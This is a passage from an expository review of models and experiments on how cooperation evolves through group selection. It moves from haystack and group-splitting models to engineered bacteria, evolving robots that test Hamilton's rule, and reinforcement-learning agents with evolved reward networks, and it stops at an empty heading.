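The threshold for pairs makes the origin of cooperation hard to explain, because a new type starts out rare. But *Strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups* (Fletcher and Zwick, 2004) shows by calculation and simulation that altruists can increase from rarity if random groups last more than one generation. This holds even when the model forbids all-altruist groups, restricts population growth or lets some agents migrate between groups. Altruists lose in the first generation, but their gains in the second can more than make up for it.

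The two results are compatible because the threshold of 1/(b^g − b) assumes that f equals c. A cooperator among defectors then leaves no offspring, a loss as severe as the one Maynard Smith assumed for timid mice in mixed haystacks. When f is larger than c, it leaves some offspring, which can help one another in the next generation.

Suppose that f is 10 and c is 1, so cooperating costs a tenth of an agent's normal offspring, and that b is 10. Cooperators are so rare that each one is paired with a defector, while almost all defectors are paired with each other. The same equations give these numbers:

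| Generations apart | Cooperators in the mixed group | Defectors in the mixed group | Cooperators' share of the mixed group | Descendants of a typical defector elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 20 | 0.31 | 10 |
| 2 | 107 | 264 | 0.29 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,265 | 3,405 | 0.27 | 1,000 |

Pooling after one generation would leave the cooperator with 9 descendants, against 10 for a typical defector. In the second generation, each of those nine has eight cooperators among its 28 companions and leaves almost 12 offspring. Pooling now yields 107 descendants of the cooperator, against 100 of a typical defector, so cooperators have spread even though their share of the mixed group has kept falling. They continue to multiply faster than defectors in other groups as long as more than a tenth of their companions cooperate. After that they multiply more slowly, so even without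 mutation there is a limit to how long isolation helps them here.

Cooperators in this example can succeed however rare they are at first, because their success does not depend on two of them meeting at the start. But with f = 10 and two generations of isolation, the benefit b must be more than about 6.5 times c. If b is 5 times c, cooperators fall just short after two generations, with 97 descendants against 100, but are ahead after three, with 1,038 against 1,000. If f equals c, no benefit is large enough, because the lone cooperator has no offspring.

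Santos and Szathmáry object that strong altruism still needs assortment, as the older rule held. They argue that groups lasting several generations only postpone the assortment, and that Hamilton's negative result still holds for random groups lasting one generation. The example supports this, since the pairs form at random, but by the second generation the cooperators are surrounded by siblings while most defectors have no cooperators near them. Fletcher and Zwick agree that assortment is necessary, but claim that it arises by itself when groups last longer, without any ability to recognise cooperators or tendency to settle near them. They report the same result with kin selection ruled out, so assortment can apparently arise without shared descent.

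The disagreement is mostly about what to call a random group, but it matters for the cycle because random regrouping is much easier to find in nature than a mechanism that sorts cooperators from defectors. If Fletcher and Zwick are right, quite simple organisms could meet the conditions for strong altruism.

### Letting group size evolve

In all these models the researcher chooses the group size and the isolation time, so finding that cooperators last in groups of four that mix every eight generations does not explain why any organism would live like that. In *The Concurrent Evolution of Cooperation and the Population Structures that Support it*, Powers, Penn and Watson (2011) argue that an account of how cooperation began must also explain where the favourable groups came from, and that cooperation can itself help to create them.

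In their model, each agent has one gene for cooperating or defecting and another for the number of founders it prefers in a group, from 1 to 40. Agents form groups at random with others that prefer the same number. The groups reproduce for five generations and then mix. Every agent starts out preferring groups of 20, and both genes occasionally mutate. The simulation follows 1,000 agents through 6,000 cycles.

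Small groups differ more from one another by chance, so selection favours cooperators more strongly in them. Cooperation therefore becomes more common among agents that prefer small groups. These agents receive more help, leave more offspring and pass on the genes for cooperation and for preferring small groups together. The researchers tested this explanation by giving every group cooperators and defectors in the same proportions as the whole population, whatever size the group preferred. Without the link between preferred size and cooperation, preferred size stayed about where it was and cooperation did not spread.

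How easily the process starts depends on the game. Here a cooperator provides b to itself as well as to its partner. It pays a cost of 1, or half that if the partner cooperates too. The researchers compared two values of b:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, b = 0.9 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Defector, b = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cooperator, b = 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Defector, b = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0 |

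The game is a prisoner's dilemma when b = 0.9 and a snowdrift game when b = 1.1. In a snowdrift game, a player does better by cooperating against a defector and by defecting against a cooperator. For example, two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift would each like the other to dig, but would rather dig alone than stay stuck. At b = 1.1, cooperators in a single large group settle at one sixth of the population.

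In both games the preferred number of founders fell almost to one and nearly all agents cooperated. A group with a single founder contains only its descendants, so defectors can enter it only by mutation. In the snowdrift game, even a slight reduction from 20 founders increased cooperation, and the preferred size fell steadily. In the prisoner's dilemma, slight reductions made no difference until groups had only about six founders. The preferred size drifted up and down until a mutant that preferred very small groups appeared by chance, and this preference then spread quickly. If this population had started with groups much larger than 20, it might never have evolved a preference for small ones.

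The difference comes from how much the groups vary, as Powers, Penn and Watson had argued in *The Efficacy of Group Selection is Increased by Coexistence Dynamics within Groups* (2008). If a share P of the population cooperates, random groups with S founders have a between-group variance of P(1 − P)/S. When defectors drive cooperators almost to extinction, P and the variance are both close to zero, however the groups form. If one agent in a thousand cooperates, groups with 20 founders have a variance of 0.00005. If one in six cooperates, as in the snowdrift game, the variance is 0.007, about 140 times as large. When the two types can coexist inside a group, there is always variation for selection between groups to act on.

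They tested this with a model in which agents compete for resources. Cooperators use less and leave more for others, which is close to the restraint that interested Wynne-Edwards. As a result, a group of only cooperators grows to about twice the size of a group of only defectors, so limited food does not make all groups equally large. When defectors drove cooperators out of mixed groups, cooperators took over the population if groups had few founders but died out if groups had more than ten. When the two types could coexist, grouping raised the share of cooperators at every founding size from 1 to 100.

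The increase could be small for large groups, and it was smaller when the cooperators' natural share inside a group was 2 per cent instead of 17 per cent. These cooperators are also weak altruists, because their restraint benefits themselves as well as others. The result therefore helps explain how cooperation could begin to affect group size, but it does not show that strong altruism can survive in groups of 50 or 100.

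Powers and colleagues suggest that weak altruism could shrink groups until they are small enough for strong altruism to spread. A further test in the 2011 paper makes this idea more plausible. The researchers gave larger groups an advantage, such as better defence against predators. Agents playing the snowdrift game still evolved towards smaller and more cooperative groups, but those playing the prisoner's dilemma did not, because drift alone could not overcome the advantage of large groups.

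This answers the objection for group size, but the researcher still sets the isolation time, which is always five generations in the 2011 model. The 2011 argument could in principle extend to any inherited trait that changes how a population is divided, provided the agents with the trait are the ones that live under the new arrangement. It would be difficult to apply to isolation time in this model because all groups mix at the same moment, so an agent that would benefit from mixing earlier or later cannot. Powers and colleagues chose a common mixing time to keep the analysis simple, and mention that a shortage of local resources could trigger mixing in nature.

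## Groups that leak and split

Many animal groups never mix into a common pool. A troop of monkeys gains and loses a few members at a time, and splits in two when it grows too large. If the habitat has room for only a fixed number of troops, each new troop replaces an existing one. Cooperative groups can then spread by splitting more often than other groups.

Traulsen and Nowak (2006), in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection*, built a minimal model of this process. The population consists of m groups with at most n members each. Members play the prisoner's dilemma with one another, and higher payoffs slightly raise their chances of reproducing. The model repeats these steps:

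- One individual from the whole population reproduces, and its offspring joins the same group.
- If the group has now reached its maximum size, it splits with a small probability q. Its members scatter at random between two daughter groups, and some other group dies out.
- If a full group does not split, one of its members dies at random instead.

No rule rewards cooperative groups directly. They split more often only because their members have higher payoffs and therefore more offspring.

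### The odds of a takeover

Traulsen and Nowak start with one cooperator in a population of defectors and calculate how likely its descendants are to take over every group. A gene with no effect would do so with probability 1/(nm), since each of the nm individuals has the same chance. Selection favours cooperation, by their definition, if a cooperator's chance is better than that. The condition is

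b/c > 1 + n/m.

It comes from a takeover in two stages. Splits are so rare that every group becomes all cooperators or all defectors before it splits. The lone cooperator's line must therefore take over its own group first, and copies of that group must then replace all the others. Let w be a small number that measures how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. The cooperator's line takes over its group with probability

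(1/n) × [1 − (w/2)(n − 1)(c + b/(n − 1))].

Here c + b/(n − 1) is a defector's lead over a cooperator in the same group, and the cooperators have to overcome it in n − 1 replacements. Between groups the lead is theirs, because members of an all-cooperator group earn b − c each and members of an all-defector group earn nothing. One cooperative group replaces the other m − 1 with probability

(1/m) × [1 + (w/2)(m − 1)(b − c)].

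The product of the two is greater than 1/(nm) if (m − 1)(b − c) exceeds (n − 1)c + b, which simplifies to b/c > 1 + n/(m − 2). When there are many groups, this is approximately b/c > 1 + n/m. Cooperators do better when groups are small, because they face fewer replacements with the odds against them, and when there are many groups, because they face more replacements with the odds in their favour.

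The condition holds only for weak selection, rare splitting and many groups. Meeting it also means only that a cooperator is more likely to take over than a gene with no effect, and the difference can be small. With 50 groups of ten, b = 2, c = 1 and w = 0.001, the ratio b/c is well above the required 1.2, but the cooperator's chance of taking over is 0.00204, against 0.00200 for the gene with no effect.

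### Why a few migrants matter

Traulsen and Nowak also let individuals move between groups. If a group sends out z migrants on average before it splits, the condition becomes

b/c > 1 + z + n/m.

Group size hardly affects how much each migrant harms cooperators. In a group of size n, a migrant's descendants take over only about one time in n, but a takeover involves about n replacements, and defectors have the advantage in each. These effects cancel, so each migrant sets cooperators back by about c, while each split moves them ahead by b − c.

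Migration changes the example as follows. The last column comes from the same two-stage calculation, with takeovers by migrants added to the second stage.

| Migrants per group before it splits | b/c must exceed | Cooperator's chance of taking over if b/c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 0.00204 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 0.00199 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 0.00195 |

A single migrant per group is enough to push the cooperator's chance below 0.00200. Cooperators migrate as readily as defectors, but they are less likely to take over the group they enter. The difference is slight under weak selection but grows quickly as selection becomes stronger. If defectors reproduce twice as fast as cooperators in the same group of ten, a defector that enters a group of cooperators takes it over about half the time, while a cooperator that enters a group of defectors takes it over about once in a thousand attempts.

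The harm that migration does to cooperation also depends on how individuals move. Pichugin (2015) compared four modes of migration that differ in how much the migrants coordinate, and found that strong altruism evolved only under the coordinated modes. This is probably because cooperators who travel together can still help each other when they arrive.

Large groups with a lot of migration can also differ from one another more than expected. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* shows that individuals in such groups have a very high share of close relatives around them more often than a bell curve would predict, so even a rare altruistic gene is sometimes concentrated in one group. But the altruists in that model give only conditionally, which protects them in the many groups where they are scarce.

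### Splitting at random

Selection inside groups and migration between them both make groups more alike. A random split makes them differ again. Suppose a group of ten splits into two groups of five:

| Defectors in the group of ten | Chance that one daughter group has none |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 4 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.8% |

When a group with a single defector splits in two, one of the daughter groups starts out entirely cooperative. Splitting can therefore free part of a group from defectors while they are still few. It is much less effective in large groups. If a group of 100 with ten defectors splits in half at random, all ten end up in the same half only about once in 800 splits.

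Traulsen and Nowak derived their condition for groups that split so rarely that each is already all of one type when it splits. Random splitting then adds little to the differences between groups, which come from one type taking over a group by chance. If groups split sooner, the way their members are divided matters more.

### Many large groups

Chance has almost no effect in very large groups. Cooney, Levin and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Within and Among Competing Groups*, model this case with a differential equation for an unlimited number of groups. Defectors steadily gain inside every mixed group. Groups with higher average payoffs make exact copies of themselves, which replace other groups. The parameter λ is the strength of this competition between groups relative to selection within them.

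Since copying creates no new differences, the outcome depends on how many groups are almost entirely cooperative at the start. A number θ describes this. When θ is 1, one group in a hundred starts with more than 99 per cent cooperators, and when θ is 2, only one in ten thousand does. For the prisoner's dilemma, the condition that Cooney and colleagues derive for cooperation to last can be written

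b/c > 1 + θ/λ.

Defectors in an almost fully cooperative group multiply at rate c relative to the cooperators. The share of groups still above 99 per cent cooperation therefore shrinks at rate θc. If all the other groups consist of defectors, competition between groups makes this share grow at rate λ(b − c). Cooperation lasts if λ(b − c) exceeds θc.

With b = 3, c = 1 and θ = 1, λ must be more than 0.5. At λ = 1 the average payoff settles at 1, half of what an all-cooperator group earns, and at λ = 2 it settles at 1.5. Stronger competition between groups brings the average closer to 2.

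In games where a mixed group has the highest average payoff, even unlimited competition between groups does not bring the population to that payoff. In one example, b = 3, c = 1, and two cooperators who meet each lose 1.5 because their efforts partly duplicate each other. Average payoff is highest, at 0.67, in a group where two thirds cooperate, while an all-cooperator group earns 0.5. The population's long-run average can approach 0.5 but never exceed it. Mixed groups keep shifting towards defection, so the population depends on almost fully cooperative groups to replace them, and those groups would take over if the average fell far enough below their payoff. Cooney and colleagues call this the "shadow of lower-level selection".

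### Competition between neighbours

In these models a successful group can replace any other group. But a new group usually settles near its parent, so cooperative groups tend to have cooperative neighbours. If groups compete mainly with their neighbours, cooperative groups face the hardest competition. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, measured how much of the cooperative groups' advantage this local competition removes.

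In this model, groups are arranged on a ring. Defectors reproduce faster than cooperators within a group, but cooperative groups reproduce faster than other groups. Members of neighbouring groups sometimes trade places. The model has two versions, which differ only in whether groups compete locally or globally. In the local version, a new group replaces a neighbour of its parent. In the global version, any group on the ring may die, and the groups between it and the parent shift along to make room, so new groups still settle beside their parents.

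Let r₀ be the relatedness between members of the same group and r₁ the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups. Here b is the gain in a group's reproduction when all its members cooperate instead of none, and c is the loss in a cooperator's own reproduction. If there are many groups, selection is weak, and individuals are as likely to die through competition inside their group as through its replacement, cooperators increase when

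- b/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀ with global competition;
- b/c > (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁) with local competition.

If r₀ is 0.1 and r₁ is 0.05, the required ratio doubles from 9 to 18. Relatedness within groups tends to be somewhat higher under local competition, which helps cooperators, but Akdeniz and van Veelen prove that this never makes up for the loss when there are more than three groups. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* gives the general requirement that agents must cooperate more locally than they compete.

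This affects research on real populations, where biologists often use measured genetic differences between groups to calculate how large the benefit of cooperation must be. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that the usual formula, which assumes global competition, makes conditions look too favourable. Among the Shilluk, whose settlements lie in a line along the Nile, feuds usually break out between direct neighbours. The effect should be weaker where groups move around, and in *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) vary its strength in their simulations by changing how many groups move.

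The objection mostly doesn't apply to Traulsen and Nowak's condition without migration. They derived it for the case where nearly every group is all cooperators or all defectors, and Akdeniz and van Veelen find that local and global competition give the same result in that case. When one cooperative group replaces another, the number of cooperative groups stays the same. That number changes only where a cooperative group borders a group of defectors, and there the cooperative group has its full advantage. The objection matters more when migration keeps groups mixed, which is the more realistic case.

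### When groups play the dilemma too

In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models*, Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli (2026) model groups that also play a prisoner's dilemma against their neighbours, so a cooperative group lowers its own payoff to benefit the groups next to it. Cooperation is at a disadvantage both inside groups and between them, and it disappears if every group can interact with every other.

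The main simulations put 1,000 groups of about 100 members on a ring. Each member has a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, and a group's level is the average of its members' levels. With b = 2.5 and c = 1, the payoffs at the border between a long block of fully cooperative groups and a long block of defecting groups are:

| Group | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperative, inside its block | 1.5 |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.25 |
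| Defecting, at the border | 1.25 |
| Defecting, inside its block | 0 |

Suppose groups with high payoffs split more often, and one daughter group replaces a random neighbour. Groups inside a block of cooperative groups do best, but they only replace other cooperative groups. At the border, the defecting group splits more often than the cooperative one, so defectors advance. In the simulations, cooperation vanished under this rule even without selection inside groups.

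The result changes if the daughter replaces the neighbour with the lowest payoff. The cooperative group at the border has a cooperative neighbour with a payoff of 1.5 and a defecting neighbour with a payoff of 1.25, so its daughter replaces the defecting one. The defecting group at the border has a cooperative neighbour with a payoff of 0.25 and a defecting neighbour with a payoff of 0, so its daughter also replaces the defecting one. Cooperators therefore advance even if the groups that split are picked at random.

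In the simulations, some cooperation lasted under this rule despite selection against it inside groups. It also lasted when a group died and its best-performing neighbour filled the gap. Ispolatov and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs selection among neighbouring groups but not across the whole population. On a square grid of 2,500 groups with b = 4.5, the average level of cooperation settled at 0.59, or at 0.51 when selection inside groups was twice as strong.

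Local competition therefore does not always hurt cooperators, but the result depends on which neighbour loses its place. The study assumes that the weakest neighbour does, and offers no evidence that real groups compete this way. Cooperation also reached higher levels when groups split more unevenly than they would if members were divided at random. The grid runs used these uneven splits, in which members with similar levels of cooperation tend to leave together.

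### A test of realistic conditions

Agner Fog considers many mathematical models of group selection too simplified to settle whether it works in nature. *Simulation of group selection models* (Fog, 2026) compares eight mechanisms, including the haystack model, islands where groups with few altruists die out more often, and punishment of selfish members. For each mechanism, Fog varied the parameters to find the values at which altruism takes over, selfishness takes over, or both persist.

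Altruism won only under very restrictive conditions. Fog finds that eusocial insects such as ants and termites meet those conditions, as do some parasites and a few other species, but that humans and most other group-living animals probably never did.

Two of the mechanisms show why migration and splitting matter. In one, a gene makes group members keep outsiders away. Fog's *Computer simulation of biological evolution in structured populations*, a guide to the simulation program, explains that this gene can spread without increasing fitness because it reduces competition from other genes. In a simulation of insect nests, altruism repeatedly appeared and died out until the gene for excluding outsiders became common. Altruism then spread in the areas where that gene was common.

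In the other mechanism, which Fog added, groups hold territories that only their altruistic members fight for. Groups with more altruists win land, grow and split, and chance differences between the daughter groups add to the variation that group selection acts on. Fog considers this model more realistic for humans and more effective than one with separate islands, but had to use unrealistic settings to make altruism spread in a demonstration. Fog concludes that human altruism and warfare could not have evolved by genetic group selection alone, and that culture, leadership, reward and punishment must have played a part.

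The conclusion about humans depends on which settings count as realistic, and evidence about early human groups is thin. Fog also writes that all quantitative models contradict the idea that group selection contributed to human evolution. This is too strong, because Traulsen and Nowak, and Cooney and colleagues, derive conditions for cooperation without estimating whether early humans met them. Traulsen and Nowak's condition still points in the same direction as Fog's result. If a group lasts ten generations and sends out two migrants in each, z is 20 and the benefit must be more than 21 times the cost. The formula is not exact when migration is this frequent, but it shows roughly how closed groups would have to be.

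## Pooling tested in bacteria, robots and learning agents

Fog judged models of group selection by how realistic their settings were. Three research teams instead built the cycle of isolation and pooling, using bacteria in 2009, simulated robots in 2011 and learning programs in 2018.

### Bacteria that share a defence

Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, engineered two strains of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Producers, the cooperators, make a signal molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for resistance to the antibiotic chloramphenicol. Non-producers, the defectors, respond to the molecule but do not make it. When the antibiotic is present, more of the molecule helps every cell in a culture grow, but only producers use resources to make it. The researchers chose engineered strains because wild bacteria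 may already have evolved ways to limit non-producers.

They first mixed the strains in 12 proportions, from no producers to only producers. The cultures grew without the antibiotic, and the researchers then diluted them a hundredfold into medium that contained it. After 12 to 13 hours, non-producers had outgrown producers in the mixed cultures. But cultures that started with more producers had grown much larger, and the correlation between the starting share of producers and final size was 0.988 over 21 trials.

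The researchers then pooled equal volumes of the ten mixed cultures, which had started with 10 to 95 per cent producers. In the 19 trials where they measured the pool, the overall share of producers rose by an average of 0.105, with a standard deviation of 0.011. This result demonstrated Simpson's paradox in living cells. The pool left out the all-producer culture, so the gain did not depend on a group without defectors.

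In this first experiment the researchers created the large differences between cultures by choosing the proportions. They next tried to produce such differences by chance. They diluted a half-and-half mixture so strongly that each of 288 small wells received only a few founding cells, let the founders multiply without the antibiotic, and then repeated the antibiotic treatment. The table shows the differences expected from chance alone at the dilutions they tried. The middle column is V from Wilson's trait-group model, calculated for wells that received at least one cell.

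| Average founders per well | Share of variation that lies between wells (V) | Wells expected to start with producers only |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.51 | 61 |
| 4.8 | 0.27 | 24 |
| 9.6 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 19.2 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.005 | 0 |

Producers gained overall when the average number of founders per well was small enough. The researchers then repeated the cycle, starting with 10 per cent producers and using the pooled cells of each round to found the wells of the next. With an average of two to three founders, producers rose to more than 95 per cent of the population in five rounds.

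Cooperators were fairly rare at the start of this run. With 2.5 founders per well, only about seven of the 288 wells would have started with producers alone. The result in the early rounds therefore depended on a few wells, and the researchers found more variation between their three plates in those rounds.

The timing of pooling also mattered. If the cultures grow until they stop, one that started with 20 per cent producers ends up about as large as one that started with 80 per cent, and the paradox disappears. The antibiotic slowed the cultures with fewer producers, but they could catch up given enough time. This is the effect of a food limit that Frank described. Chuang and colleagues avoided it by pooling after 12 hours. They also grew the cultures without the antibiotic before each round of selection, so the experiment shows that the cycle can work under favourable conditions, but not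 how often such conditions occur in nature.

Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017), in *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, looked for a way the bacteria could cause the strong dilution themselves. They used a similar pair of strains but a different antibiotic, gentamicin, which kills cells that lack the shared defence. They started with 20 per cent producers and so many cells that all the wells were alike. The population collapsed because it had too little of the signal molecule to protect it, and the collapse was most severe at the higher of two doses. When the researchers spread the few survivors over new wells, many wells received only one type of cell. Producer-only wells recovered far better than the others, so producers typically increased in the pool.

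In this system, the spread of defectors eventually creates the small groups in which cooperators do well. The evidence for the recovery is less direct than for the collapse. The researchers followed some sets of wells through the second round, but they mostly measured producer-only and non-producer-only groups separately and worked out what a pool of them would contain. Mutants that resisted the antibiotic without the signal molecule also appeared, though they mattered less when the collapse was severe.

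### Compartments left until defectors win

In the first bacterial experiment, pooling came early enough for producers to survive in mixed cultures. *Emergent cooperative behavior in transient compartments* (Arenzon and Peliti, 2023) models much later pooling. Random numbers of founders enter separate compartments, and defectors take over every compartment that contains at least one defector, as aggressive mice do in Maynard Smith's haystacks. Compartments with only cooperators grow to a fixed maximum size. All the compartments then mix, and the cycle repeats.

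Rare cooperators can still spread in this model, because some of them are alone in their compartments. If the average number of founders is set by λ, a cooperator has no companions with probability e^−λ. It then leaves M descendants, where M is the maximum size, and otherwise it leaves none. A defector among defectors leaves one. Cooperators therefore increase from rarity if

M·e^−λ > 1, or λ < ln M.

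When M is 100, the limit is about 4.6 founders. At λ = 3, a cooperator is alone 5 per cent of the time and leaves five descendants on average. At λ = 6, it leaves 0.25.

A founder can be alone because the number of founders varies between compartments. If every compartment starts with exactly two founders, a rare cooperator's line dies out, as it does in Maynard Smith's model. Arenzon and Peliti conclude that diversity in group size can be as important to cooperation as diversity in composition. In the bacterial experiment with an average of 2.4 founders per well, about a quarter of the occupied wells would have had a single founder.

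In their model, a larger benefit can harm cooperators, because cooperators help the defectors in their compartment multiply before they themselves disappear. A compartment that starts with three cooperators and one defector ends up with 16 defectors if b is twice c, and with 64 if b is three times c. A compartment that starts with four cooperators reaches 100 in both cases. With M = 100 and b = 2c, cooperators take over completely only if λ is below about 3.7. Between 3.7 and 4.6 the two types coexist, and above 4.6 only defectors remain.

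This result depends on the late pooling and on the fixed maximum size. In Cooper and Wallace's model, where all-cooperator groups have no such limit, larger benefits favoured cooperation. Arenzon and Peliti did not study earlier pooling, but they point out that it could help cooperators, because some would survive in mixed compartments, or hurt them, because all-cooperator compartments might not have finished growing. Geyrhofer and Brenner modelled bacteria that break down an antibiotic for the whole group and also found that the two types were likely to coexist in the long term.

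### Robots with known relatives

The 2009 bacterial experiment did not measure the cost to a cell of producing the signal molecule or the benefit to other cells, so it could not test whether cooperation appears exactly where Hamilton's rule predicts. Such costs and benefits are very hard to measure in living populations. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler addressed this problem with engineered microbes in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (2010). Waibel, Floreano and Keller avoided it in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (2011) by setting the costs and benefits themselves in a population of simulated robots.

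Each group had eight robots in a square arena with eight food items. The robots, modeled on real machines about 2 centimetres wide, had to find the items and push them to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item either kept a reward of c or gave it up so that the other seven robots shared a reward of b. A small neural network controlled each robot's wheels and its decision to share, and 33 genes set the strengths of the network's connections. The genes started with random values, so the robots initially shared about half of the items they delivered.

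The population contained 1,600 robots in 200 groups. After ten one-minute trials, the program pooled all the robots and selected genomes for the next generation with probabilities proportional to their rewards. It occasionally recombined and mutated the genes, then formed new groups. Groups therefore lasted one generation, which is too short for strong altruism to spread when groups form at random.

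The researchers varied relatedness by filling groups with copies of a few randomly chosen genomes:

| Make-up of a group of eight | Chance that a given groupmate is a copy of oneself, on average |
|---|---|
| Eight different robots | 0 |
| Three copies, three copies and two copies | 0.25 |
| Six copies and two single robots | 0.54 |
| Seven copies and one single robot | 0.75 |
| Eight copies | 1 |

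These chances are almost exactly equal to the relatedness r, because the founding genomes came at random from the whole population. The single robots in the third and fourth kinds of group had no relatives there, but average relatedness was what mattered. Robots could not recognise copies of themselves or remember past encounters, so a genome could not make its carrier share only when relatives were present.

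Waibel and colleagues combined the five levels of relatedness with five ratios of cost to benefit and ran 20 separate populations of each combination for 500 generations. In every case, sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller. In groups of unrelated robots, it fell almost to zero even when c/b was 0.01, which made a shared item worth a hundred times as much to the others as a kept item was to its finder.

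The rule predicts no selection either way when r equals c/b. In populations where the two were equal, sharing stayed near its starting level of one half on average, but drifted up in some and down in others. The standardised variance between populations was 0.204, compared with 0.018 when the rule favoured sharing and 0.015 when it favoured keeping. This is strong evidence for the rule, because its predictions held at the boundary as well as on either side.

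The experiment also tested the rule under conditions where two assumptions of its simplest derivations did not hold, namely that mutations have weak effects and that genes act independently. In the two sets of populations that the researchers examined more closely, over 40 per cent of medium-sized mutations changed a robot's foraging success by more than a quarter, and the effect of one mutation depended on another gene in almost 60 per cent of cases.

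The experiment still assumed that a shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared, so the simple rule did not need Van Veelen's extra terms. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a review, describes a related experiment in which some food items were too heavy for one robot to push. Related robots evolved to push these together, while unrelated robots concentrated on small items they could deliver alone. Pushing a heavy item is useful only if another robot also pushes, so this experiment is closer to the cases that need the extra terms, but the precise agreement with Hamilton's rule comes from the sharing experiment.

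The researchers ran all 500 generations in simulation because using real robots was not feasible, but their earlier work had shown that genomes evolved in simulation produce similar behaviour in real robots. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* reports the same contrast in its simplest form, from a different simulation. Robots without memory foraged in pairs, either with a random partner or with a copy of themselves. In ten runs of 500 generations, helping became common among copies. Robots in random pairs evolved to avoid helping, so they helped even less often than they would have by accident.

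### Learning agents drawn from a pool

Robots in these experiments kept the same behaviour for life. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) studied agents that also learn through reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to increase a numerical reward. Five agents at a time, drawn from a pool of 50, played one of two games for 1,000 steps before returning to the pool.

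In Cleanup, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, but apples grow only if someone leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby and never return to a patch the agents have stripped. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group collects more if everyone holds back. Agents can also spend one point to fine another agent 50 points.

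An agent rewarded only for its own apples has no reason to clean. The researchers therefore gave agents a second source of reward, a very small neural network that converted all five players' recent rewards into an extra reward or penalty. Depending on the network's settings, other players' success could raise an agent's reward, lower it or leave it unchanged. Agents learned within games, while the networks' settings evolved over many games by copying and mutation.

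The researchers compared two ways of forming groups. Random matching drew players from the pool by chance, while assortative matching ranked agents by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped those of similar rank. The researchers also compared individual and shared reward networks. An individual network belonged to one agent and evolved according to that agent's apples and fines. In the shared version, all five players received the same reward network for a game, and it evolved according to the group's total score. Each player still had its own policy network, which chose its actions and evolved according to its own score.

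| Reward network | Matching | Total score in Cleanup | Total score in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately better |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | Very high | Very high |

Agents in Harvest score 400 if they all pick as fast as they can. In Cleanup, individual networks failed under random matching, which agrees with the older result on random regrouping. Assortative matching did not help agents without reward networks, probably because they learned only from their own apples and had no reason to clean, so there were few cooperative agents to bring together.

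Wang and colleagues emphasise that shared networks succeed without any signal of who is cooperative. But matching was random only for the policy networks. In each game, every reward network was matched with four copies of itself, much like the robots in groups of eight copies. No reward network could do better than another in the same group, so selection within groups could not favour selfish ones. The researchers note that their method differs from standard group selection because policy networks constantly change partners. It is closer to a population adopting the norms of its most successful groups, as they also suggest.

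The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, the two parts of the network had large effects in opposite directions, perhaps because agents also had to discourage one another from picking too much. Results were worse and less stable when the reward networks used agents' expected earnings instead of their recent earnings, since agents first had to learn to predict what they would earn.

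Each agent could see the others' earnings exactly, which makes concern for others much easier to evolve than in most real groups. The researchers suggest studying noisy signals and deception next. A later paper on the same game, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), says in its summary of the result that altruistic motives evolved when group members' fitnesses were tied together but not when fitness depended on individual rewards. This omits assortative matching, under which altruistic motives evolved even when fitness depended on individual rewards.

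### Chance, copying and choice

The differences between groups had a different source in each of the three experiments. The table uses r to compare them. For the bacteria, r roughly equals V, because the cultures contained very many cells by the time they were exposed to the antibiotic.

| Experiment | Source of the differences between groups | Assortment r |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria in hand-mixed cultures | Proportions chosen by the researchers | About 0.3 |
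| Bacteria in diluted wells | Chance, with two to three founders on average | About 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Robots | Copies of one or more genomes | 0 to 1, as set |
| Learning agents with shared reward networks | One reward network for all five players | 1 for the reward networks |
| Learning agents under assortative matching | Ranking by recent behaviour | Not given, but above 0 |

In the diluted wells, founding cells come together at random, but each multiplies before the antibiotic arrives, so a well with three founders resembles a robot group made from three genomes. The bacteria produced their copies by ordinary growth, while a program made the robots' copies.

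Small founding samples are the easiest source of differences to imagine in nature, but their effect shrinks quickly as the number of founders rises. With about 19 founders, r is only 0.06, so by Hamilton's rule the benefit would have to be about 18 times the cost. Copying also has a natural counterpart. Waibel and colleagues compare their groups to insect colonies whose workers are all offspring of one queen.

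Assortative matching can bring cooperators together whatever their ancestry, but it needs reliable information about behaviour. In Cleanup, agents were ranked by the number of steps they had spent cleaning, which is hard to fake because cleaning is the cooperative act. In Harvest, agents ranked as cooperative if they had earned less than the group's average. An agent that was bad at finding apples would also have ranked as cooperative, so this measure would be risky outside a population that learns to play well.

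### Work from 2025 and 2026

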